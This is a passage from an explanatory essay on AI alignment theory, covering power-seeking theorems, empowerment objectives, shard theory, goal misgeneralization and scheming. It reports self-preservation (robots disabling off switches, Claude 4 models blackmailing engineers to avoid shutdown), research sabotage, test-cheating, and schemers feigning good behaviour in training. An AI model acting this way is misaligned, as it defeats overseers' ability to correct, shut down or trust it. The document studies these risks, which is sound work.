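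Real choices rarely meet any of these conditions, because most options involve gaining one thing and giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. A version of his proof with four drinks shows why. One power lets an agent rule out one drink, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other power lets it raise the chance of one drink to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that values cola at 0 and the other drinks at 1 scores 1 on average with the first power and 5/6 with the second. An agent that values coffee at 1 and the other drinks at 0 scores 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which power agents will tend to choose.

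Near-absolute power is the exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could choose any lottery over outcomes, so no expected utility maximiser could do better in any other situation. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. An AI with a real chance of gaining such power may be willing to give up a lot for it. But if future AIs live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, the theorems predict little about them.

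### More than one goal

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may find power useful and still refuse to gain it in ways that conflict with its other goals. The argument supports fears of catastrophe only if it shows that AIs will want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion from philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal.

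The best reply is that the content of Thorstad's goals restrains him, not their number. One utility function can combine money, welfare and fairness, and the theorems already cover such functions. An AI with ten goals, none of them about people, would have more uses for power than an AI with one, and no more reason to refrain from seeking it. A weak concern for people might not be enough either if near-absolute power were available.

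Thorstad can answer that permutations reveal little about which goals an agent is likely to have. He imagines assigning 1 to the outcome where he helps an old woman cross the road and −100 to the outcome where he robs her. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. He argues that AIs capable of moral learning may be similar. When he told GPT-4o, an older language model, to suppose its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still rejected infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research.

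That conversation is weak evidence about how an AI would act if it could take power. But Thorstad's general point is good. The probability of a goal depends on how developers train the system, and a count of permutations contains no information about training.

One agent can also gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

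### Other kinds of goal

Goals that depend on context could weaken the tendency by reducing the number of outcomes at stake, though this is an argument rather than a theorem. Suppose a robot cares only about the one drink Ruth has at work, at nine o'clock. If somebody wants to shut it down at ten, staying on affects nothing it cares about, so it has no reason to resist. If they want to shut it down at eight, three outcomes are still open, and staying on is again best for 3/4 of the assignments.

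However, a goal that is active only in one context can still be about the distant future. At work, the robot might want Ruth to be healthy in 50 years. While that goal is active, it gives the robot as much reason to protect itself as a permanent goal would. The robot might even want to guard against what it will do at home, where it has a different goal.

Having several such goals could also make resistance more likely. Suppose a robot has a different goal in each of three contexts, each goal ranks shutdown and the three drinks at random, and the robot can permanently disable its off switch in any context. The chance that all three goals rank shutdown highest is 1/64, so about 98% of these robots have at least one goal that favours disabling the switch, compared with 75% of robots with a single goal. This assumes that no other goal leads the robot to shut itself down before it disables the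 switch.

For compositional goals, the chance that shutdown is best depends on the prior and need not be tiny. With equal weights in the pixel example, the chance that dying was best was about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. But if "shutdown" is a word in the earlier 16-word language, the goal of being shut down has a probability of 1/32, however many outcomes staying on makes possible. Swapping outcomes doesn't restore the extreme figure, because a swapped goal may take many more words to describe and so be much less probable. Most of the probability may still lie on goals that favour staying on, and goals with several steps give a direct reason for this. A robot that has to boil the kettle, make tea and then wash the cup will fail if somebody shuts it down after the first step.

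The tendency is weaker when goals are only partly specified. Suppose a robot has two independent random rankings of shutdown and the three drinks, and prefers one outcome to another only when both rankings agree. In 48% of cases, at least one drink beats shutdown on both rankings. In 6%, shutdown beats every drink on both. In the other 46%, no drink beats shutdown on both, but at least one is unranked against it, so the robot can accept shutdown without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes AIs with no ranking between earlier and later shutdown, with the aim of putting them in this last group.

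A system can be retargetable even if its shards don't add up to a utility function. If changing what the shards favour would reliably redirect the system from shutdown to other outcomes, the theorem applies however the shards combine. It doesn't apply if one shard always makes the system accept shutdown. Some shards may be closer to reflexes, such as going to the tap when thirsty, and changing a reflex may redirect only the next action. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less worrying and less useful than retargetability towards different final outcomes.

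## An AI objective that counts the goals people can reach

Counting possible goals, which the theorems about power do to predict what AIs will do, can also be used to decide what an AI should do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that an AI increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they have. A robot with this objective doesn't need to know whether Ruth wants coffee or tea, because it tries to make sure she can get either.

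### Measuring power in bits

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states. "Coffee", for example, is the set of all states in which Ruth has coffee. For each goal on a list, the robot calculates C, the discounted chance that Ruth would reach the goal if she pursued it. To do this, the robot uses a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, including her mistakes. C is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise, C is the discount factor γ times the average C of the states that might come next. If Ruth has one try at a coffee machine that jams half the time, and γ is 0.9, then C for coffee is 0.45.

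Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ is a number greater than 1. If she could be sure of reaching whichever of k goals she chose, with no delay, her power would be log₂ k.

Heitzig and Potham use six axioms to narrow down the formula for C, then pick the simplest formula that fits them. Seven more axioms lead to the formula for power.

| Axiom | What it requires | Effect on the formula |
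|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Swapping the chances of two goals doesn't change power | Every goal counts equally |
| Monotonicity | A better chance of reaching any goal means more power | Each term grows with C |
| Independence | A goal that is equally reachable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power | Power depends on a sum over goals |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't reach leaves power the same | Such goals add zero |
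| Reliability | Moving some chance from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one increases power | Each term grows faster than C |
| Delay | Multiplying every C by the same factor doesn't change which situation gives more power | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Additivity | Power over two unconnected situations is the sum of the power over each | The logarithm |

Under the reliability axiom, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (½)² = 1 for the coin tosses, which have four possible results between them. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. If Ruth fully controls which of k goals she reaches, her power is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k goals whatever she does, her power is −log₂ k.

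### What such a robot would do

Unlike assistance games, this approach doesn't assume that a person has a true utility function. Ruth can want coffee at work and tea at home, change her mind, or have no preference ranking between espresso and Darjeeling, and the robot still has reason to keep all of these drinks within her reach. The approach also avoids the problem that people's behaviour doesn't fully identify their rewards, although the robot still needs a model of how Ruth would pursue each possible goal.

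Heitzig and Potham derive several sensible behaviours from the formula. Suppose Ruth is noisily rational with β = 2, and the robot decides how many drinks she can choose from. With more drinks, she can reach more goals but also makes more mistakes. Her power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is six if ζ = 2. In another example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. The robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys, which raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96.

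*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tested an earlier version of the measure on a small grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot's list had one goal for each open square, and the robot did not know which square the person wanted. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

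The full objective combines everyone's power over time and gives most weight to the least powerful. At one natural setting, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking another person's last choice between two options. This weighting matters because helping one person can harm others. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to increase one person's control over a grid world, which they measured differently, and found that this could greatly reduce another person's control. But comparing people's power also requires comparable goal lists. If the robot's list divides Ruth's goals more finely than her colleague's, she will seem more powerful than she is and get less help.

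### Four more goals that coffee satisfies

Suppose the robot can create one of two situations. In X, Ruth is certain to get coffee. In Y, she can choose tea or water. For simplicity, this example ignores delay and counts her current state as one goal already reached. Her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit in X and log₂(1 + 2) = 1.58 bits in Y. A robot that looks only at this number prefers Y, which seems right because Y gives her a choice.

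The list could also include four more goals: "coffee or cola", "coffee or juice", "coffee or soup" and "coffee or hot chocolate". Coffee satisfies all four, while tea and water satisfy none. Ruth's power in X would then rise to log₂(1 + 5) = 2.58 bits, and the robot would prefer X, even though the kitchen hasn't changed and X still gives her no choice.

The axioms make this unavoidable. Adding an unreachable goal to the list leaves Ruth's power the same, and making that goal reachable increases it. Every reachable goal therefore adds to her power, even if it differs from another only in drinks she can't get. An exact rewording of "coffee" would not count twice, because it describes the same set of states. Neutrality gives each goal the same weight, much as the principle of indifference gives each possibility the same probability.

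The list can also affect whether people keep control of the robot. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause button. The working button gives a person one bit of power, because "robot paused" and "robot not paused" are both on the list, but the person loses the robot's help while it is paused. In a simulation where this help was worth ten bits, the robot kept the button only if the chance of being paused at each step was below about 1 in 11. If the list did not distinguish a paused robot from an active one, the button would add no power and the robot would disable it. Even with both goals on the list, the robot usually disables a second button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot could never help again.

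Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a separate list of goals can distort the measure, through error or manipulation, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, add that a robot maximising this kind of power can game the choice of list. They say a companion manuscript studies this failure and a possible repair.

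### Making every state a goal

The appendix proposes a repair of its own, which is to drop the separate list and make each state of the world model a goal. "Coffee or cola" is then no longer an entry, and X goes back to 1 bit. If N is 2 to the power of I, the new formula is

N(s) = 1 + Σ (γ × p(s′))^ζ × N(s′)

The 1 counts the current state, and p(s′) is the chance that Ruth reaches the next state s′ if she tries. The robot no longer has to sum over a list of goals, which also saves computation.

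However, the result now depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose coffee can come in any of five mugs, and the model has a separate state for each. If the robot grabs a mug at random, Ruth has a 1/5 chance of reaching each state. With ζ = 2, her power in X is log₂(1 + 5 × (1/5)²) = 0.26 bits, although she is still certain to get coffee. The table shows this and some other divisions.

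| How the model divides the states | Power in X (coffee) | Power in Y (tea or water) | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state for each drink | 1 | 1.58 | Y |
| Five coffee states, and chance picks | 0.26 | 1.58 | Y |
| Five coffee states, and Ruth picks | 2.58 | 1.58 | X |
| Five states each for tea and water, and chance picks | 1 | 0.49 | X |
| Five steps in a row to make coffee | 2.58 | 1.58 | X |

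The last row may be the most worrying because Ruth makes no choices in X, yet each of the five states she passes through on the way to her coffee counts as a goal she was certain to reach. Discounting shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.9, X is worth 1.92 bits and Y 1.39, so the robot still prefers X.

The reliability axiom causes the trouble in the rows where chance picks, because it requires ζ to be above 1. With ζ = 1, five chances of 1/5 would add up to 1, and Ruth's power in X would stay at 1 bit. Dividing every drink equally finely does no harm here. If chance picks among five mugs for all three drinks, X is worth 0.26 bits and Y is worth 0.49, so the robot still prefers Y. But nothing guarantees that a learned world model will be equally detailed everywhere.

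Heitzig and Potham had noticed a version of this problem a year earlier. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, they reject single end states as goals, partly because a list of them "would not behave well under world model refinements". Goals that are sets of states avoid this weakness, since the chance of getting coffee in any mug is the same however many mugs the model distinguishes. But somebody has to choose the sets. The repair therefore replaces a dependence on how the theorist divides up goals with a dependence on how the model divides up outcomes.

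They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by a changing prior over goals. If each of the five coffee goals in the earlier example had a weight of 1/5, together they would count as one goal, and X would be worth 1 bit again. Somebody would still have to decide that the five belong together, as with the near-identical cups of tea in a reward model. If the robot instead learned the weights from Ruth's behaviour, it would gradually become an assistant that guesses what she wants, which the approach was meant to avoid.

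### Measuring influence without goals

An older measure called empowerment needs no list of goals. It measures how much information a person's actions can carry about future states, so it is high when different actions reliably lead to different results. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* used it to train a coding assistant without human feedback on the assistant's answers. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

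But empowerment counts every kind of influence, including kinds nobody wants. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot policy lets the person reach any of the goals but freezes seven switches that don't affect those goals. Another frees the switches but blocks all four goals. The second policy scores higher on empowerment, with 9 bits compared to 3.70 for the first.

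A goal list prevents this mistake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. With a list of goals, the robot can ignore where the particles are, but if every state is a goal, each particle's position counts. The list can also include goals about the order of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, if the states record enough history.

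### Preserving abilities instead of increasing them

A robot can also use a list of goals to avoid doing damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the robot a main task and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things it might later have to do. The robot then pays a penalty for changing its ability to do them. In a later version, its reward for taking action a in state s is

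R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the total reward the robot could get from the i-th of n auxiliary functions after taking the action, compared with doing nothing. A larger λ makes the robot more cautious. In one test, a robot could reach its goal sooner by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be permanently stuck. With the penalty, the robot took a longer route and left the crate movable.

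Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random and did not assume that the set included the reward people really wanted. They normally used 30, but five were enough, probably because abilities overlap. A broken machine makes many tasks harder, so the damage will show up in almost any sample of tasks.

The average penalty still depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose the auxiliary goals are coffee, tea and water, each worth 1 if the robot can achieve it. An action that makes coffee unobtainable has an average penalty of 1/3. Adding four goals that only coffee satisfies raises the penalty to 5/7. But overcounting coffee does less harm here than in Heitzig and Potham's measure. Their robot is rewarded for creating situations that satisfy the overcounted goals, whereas this one is penalized for any gain or loss in its abilities, so it becomes too careful about coffee.

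Penalising gains in ability also helps with shutdown. In the gridworld tests, a robot penalised only for losing abilities disabled its off switch, because staying on increased what it could do. The full version, which planned several steps ahead, did not disable the switch.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in a much larger game with a single auxiliary reward, which a small neural network produced by compressing what the agent saw into one number. Across four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. When a random formula produced the auxiliary reward, side effects fell by about half on one task and only slightly on the others. The choice of auxiliary goal therefore mattered, even though the goal didn't have to resemble what people wanted. *Calibrating Conservatism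 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ while the system runs.

Turner became less hopeful about using such penalties to control very powerful AI. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he said that if developers could set how much impact an AI was allowed to have, competition would push them to set it too high. He also discussed why the method measures the robot's abilities instead of the person's. One reason is that it is hard to specify everything a person could do. A robot that locked Ruth out of the kitchen might receive almost no penalty if it could still make every drink itself. Heitzig and Potham's measure would register her loss, but only if the robot's model of her behaviour was good enough to show what she could have done there.

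## Trained systems whose aims change with context

In the proposals discussed so far, somebody writes down the robot's objective. Developers can't write a goal into a neural network this way. They reward certain behaviour during training, and the network ends up with whatever aims the training produces. According to shard theory, the result is usually a collection of "shards", which are aims triggered by particular contexts, rather than one goal.

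### How reward builds a shard

Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and other researchers proposed shard theory in 2022. It covers people as well as AI systems, and *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, explains it with the example of a baby. He moves more or less at random until a lollipop reaches his tongue, where the sugar triggers an innate reward signal. The signal strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, such as one that makes him reach for a bright red disk, so they are more likely to run the next time he sees one. If crying brings lollipops within reach, the signal strengthens that too, and the two responses join into a longer routine.

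The signal is crude because the baby's innate circuitry can't recognise a lollipop. It might strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds, including pointless twitches. Most twitches fade because they rarely lead to more sugar, but anything that makes sugar slightly more likely keeps some influence. The theory therefore predicts that a simple learner will acquire many rough substitutes for what its trainers reward, each tied to the situations in which it worked. Rival accounts predict a single substitute or a desire for reward itself.

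In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward changes a network by making some computations stronger. He was disputing the common view of a reward function as a measure, given to the agent, of how good each outcome is. An agent rewarded for putting away trash may learn to recognise trash, look for it and put it away, without caring about the reward. Shard theorists point out that heroin strongly activates people's reward circuitry, yet most people avoid it because they foresee what addiction would do to everything else they value.

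Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that reinforcement learning alone won't produce a system that prefers reward to doing its task. Current models often cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. Turner doesn't count this as a desire for reward, since the model may only have learned to make tests pass.

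On the podcast AXRP, Pope divided human values into a tendency to think of certain plans first and a set of preferences among the plans a person has thought of. Asked how to get somebody's mother out of a burning building, people imagine a fire crew rescuing her, not an explosion throwing her body clear, although the explosion would also get her out. A utility function over outcomes represents the preferences but not which plans come to mind.

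### Whether the shards would merge

A simple shard is close to a reflex, but in the theory larger shards can plan using the agent's knowledge of the world. *Shard Theory* gives the example of a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her more egotistical. Her other shards, in effect, outweigh the one that would grow stronger there. *Shard Theory* describes such conflicts as bargaining, and says that perfect bargaining would make the agent behave roughly as if it maximised a blend of the shards' aims.

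Critics have asked how many neurons a shard contains and how anyone could find one. Without an answer, a theorist could explain any surprising behaviour by adding another shard. Models with several selves have the same problem. The overview itself gives the programme poor odds of success and has no good explanation of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, even though their innate reward circuitry stays crude.

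Another objection is that the shards that training produces might not last. Turner imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs while it works, it may end up with fewer of both. It would do better if the two shards were coordinated so that each gave way at the right times. Turner accepts that many agents of this kind would eventually resemble expected utility maximisers, but he considers this a mild claim, because the shards would determine the utility function. They would rule out one that foreseeably filled the universe with tiny dog-like squiggles.

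Critics reply that the shards might choose badly, that competition might force the choice too early, and that a function acceptable to an AI's shards might be terrible for people. The last reply seems the strongest, because Turner's argument explains why merging would serve the shards, which helps people only if some of the shards care about people. The overview expresses the hope that even a few such shards would secure people a share of the future.

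Merging shards also doesn't have to make goals independent of context. If Ruth wants coffee at work and tea at home, one utility function can include both wants, and her two shards have little to bargain over because they are rarely active together. It is harder to say what she would want in a hotel. The overview notes that a policy agreed among shards has to satisfy each shard only in the contexts where that shard is active, and that what the policy does elsewhere is undetermined. So knowing that an AI will end up with a single utility function doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave in new situations.

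One critic argues that varied training would favour an explicit goal, because old triggers may fail in a new environment, while an agent that knows its goal can work out new routines. Turner disagrees that training pushes every mind towards one fixed goal. The critic's argument describes the design that would perform best, but training may not find that design.

The dispute affects how dangerous a flawed goal would be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimiser drives attributes omitted from its proxy to their minimum, but the proof assumes that the optimiser maximises a fixed proxy. Turner argues that shards guide the search for plans, so an agent that values diamonds has no reason to look for plans that fool its own sense of what a diamond is. This is a reasonable answer to worries about self-deception, but Turner agrees that a superintelligent AI that valued diamonds and nothing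 about people would still be deadly.

### Running past the coin

The best-known experiments on what trained agents pursue predate shard theory. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran past the coin to the end |
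| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top-right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | There is one yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but used them for something other than what had earned the reward. The natural summary of CoinRun is that the agent learned the wrong one of two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "go right". Both goals produced the same behaviour during training, so the reward couldn't separate them. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization*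 (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The coin still had some influence on the CoinRun agent, which missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic valued the spot just before the wall most highly. A single training run had taught the actor to go right and the critic to value the wall, two different substitutes for the coin.

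The summary fits the keys and chests even less well. Only chests earned a reward, and only half the keys in the test were useful. The agent collected them all anyway, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar game, also includes both objects in the mistaken goal, which it models as a reward for keys as well as chests.

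Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally, using a list of goals. Their definition compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal on the list with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they listed one goal for each square the agent could reach. An agent that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck.

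This test treats each path separately. An agent that went to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another could count as goal-directed in both, with a different goal in each. A list of goals can include both destinations, but it doesn't explain why the agent switches. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network whose aim does change with context. Langosco's team had trained it with the cheese always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it is wrong to say of most of these mazes that the network learned the corner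 instead of the cheese. In some other mazes, it reached neither.

Always guessing that the network will go to the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, with nearly two-fifths fewer errors, by using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the paths split. They concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals. The remaining errors may be due to chance or to features they didn't measure.

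Distance could also matter to an agent with a single goal. Suppose an agent values the cheese and the corner at 10 each and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner is 20, the cheese is worth 3.5 and the corner 1.2, so the agent should go to the cheese. If a wall makes the cheese 30 steps away, it is worth only 0.4, and the agent should go to the corner even if the cheese is close in a straight line. But Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. This fits a shard that activates when cheese appears nearby, much as the smell of the station café prompts Ruth to buy coffee. It also fits a network that has one goal but judges distance poorly.

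Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of numbers roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze, though some parts couldn't be reached this way.

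They could also weaken the pull of the cheese by subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. A similar change strengthened the pull of the corner, and when they made both changes at once, each had its usual effect. This is good evidence of two partly separate influences. Their control was incomplete, though, since adding the cheese pattern didn't strengthen the cheese's pull and subtracting the corner pattern didn't weaken the corner's.

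### One goal or several

Separate parts inside a network do not prove that it has separate goals, because one goal may require several skills. Ruth might drink coffee at work and tea at home because she has two goals, one activated at work and the other at home. Or she might choose both drinks to serve a single goal, to be alert for work and asleep by eleven. Her ordinary days look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to change her surroundings without changing which drink would serve the single goal, or keep her in the same place and change which drink would serve it.

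| Test | If she has one goal | If each place activates its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| At home, somebody offers her decaf, which she likes better than tea | Takes the decaf | Has tea |
| She has urgent work to finish at home late at night | Has coffee | Has tea |
| At work, she orders the drink she will have at home tonight | Orders tea | May order coffee |

The first two tests are easier to run, but a theorist can explain away the results by redescribing the outcomes. If Ruth refuses the decaf, perhaps she has one goal that includes drinking tea in her own kitchen. The third test is harder to explain away. If she has one utility function over whole days, tea tonight has the same value whether she chooses it now or later. If she orders coffee at work and pours it away at home, that would suggest two goals, unless she learned something in between or the theorist counts the place where she ordered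 the drink as part of the outcome.

### Language models that misbehave on cue

Training a language model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it misbehave much more widely, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of preventing it. The resulting models usually did well on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The table shows how often they gave misaligned answers after the researchers added cues that resembled the harmful training data.

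| Training | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% on a question that mentioned a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when it had to answer inside a code template |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% with the same template |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question came with a teaching purpose |

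A single goal pursued by different means is a poor explanation of these results, because mentioning fish or asking for a code template doesn't change which answers would serve most goals. The cues resemble the harmful examples, as one would expect from shard theory. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn "conditional personas". The third row shows that later training on harmless chats removed nearly all of the problem, even when the cue was present.

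The researchers also studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected. The aim is to stop the model from behaving that way when the instruction is absent. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples almost eliminated this in most runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included that instruction.

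"Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the models claim to be Hitler at a substantial rate. A model following the meaning of the instruction should have done the opposite, so the similar wording was apparently enough to trigger the behaviour. But the effect varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt brought the behaviour back.

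These experiments were small and artificial, and they used older models. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When it wrote those answers itself, instead of another model writing them, misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% under the exact inoculation prompt and disappeared under two similar prompts. Training a model on its own answers is closer to how companies train their models. However, Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had already found context-dependent misalignment in 2025, in a model that had gone through RLHF later in its training.

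### How far character training carries over

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, sometimes behaved badly when they could use tools and act on their own. In tests with fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations about AI behavior learned from its earlier training text, including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

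Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios like the tests, with responses in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. A data set one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI advised users facing dilemmas but never faced one itself, produced the same improvement.

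The training on advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests. Training on scenarios like the original tests reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate to nearly zero, but that model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Such training also did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Developers can therefore make good behaviour less dependent on context, and teaching the reasons for it seems to help. But a low score on one test may show only that the model behaves well in similar situations.

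The documents a model is trained on can also affect which values it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. This resembles the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the same behaviour fits several reward functions. Here the documents appear to influence which of the possible values the model adopts.

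Evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour, and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on other documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The models, documents and tests all differed, so the results may not conflict.

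A model can be unsafe even if no single bad goal drives its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to drives and heuristics rather than to coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. It traces these drives and heuristics mainly to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and still predicts that the misbehaviour will end in catastrophe if developers don't solve it.

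### A utility function fitted to a language model

The main evidence that language models are becoming more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, and fitted a single utility function to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, whose preferences also contained fewer cycles. This counts against the view that a language model's stated preferences are just noise.

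However, coherent answers in one setting don't rule out different goals in another. A researcher who questions Ruth only in the mornings will find a coherent ranking of drinks and no sign that her evening ranking is different.

Researchers could run a stronger test by fitting a utility function to a model's choices in one role and using it to predict what the model does in another, preferably on real tasks instead of questions about hypothetical outcomes. If the prediction fails, they could adapt the test in which Ruth orders her evening drink at work. The model, in its first role, would write instructions for a copy of itself that will work in the second. If the model has one goal, it should tell the copy to do what the copy would have done anyway, provided both know the same facts. If the model tries to stop the copy from doing that, it would be evidence of separate goals.

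## The counting argument that training produces schemers

Tests like these assume that the model doesn't use them to mislead its developers. A schemer would, because it behaves well in training to gain power later for its own goals. Suppose Ruth's robot cares only about collecting teaspoons, and it knows she would send it back for retraining if it hoarded her cutlery. Until nobody can stop it, it will serve her drinks perfectly and look just like a robot that wants to help her.

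We can't tell these robots apart by their good behaviour in training, so some researchers have tried to work out which one training is more likely to produce. The best-known argument, the counting argument, is that only a few goals would make the robot honestly helpful, but almost any long-term goal could make it scheme.

### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Evan Hubinger (2022), an AI safety researcher, presents the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but obeys to stay out of hell. Hubinger says there is essentially one way to be a Christ and a few ways to be a Luther, since a Luther can rely on any of several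 equivalent Bibles. There are far more ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it in the long term and expects punishment if he disobeys.

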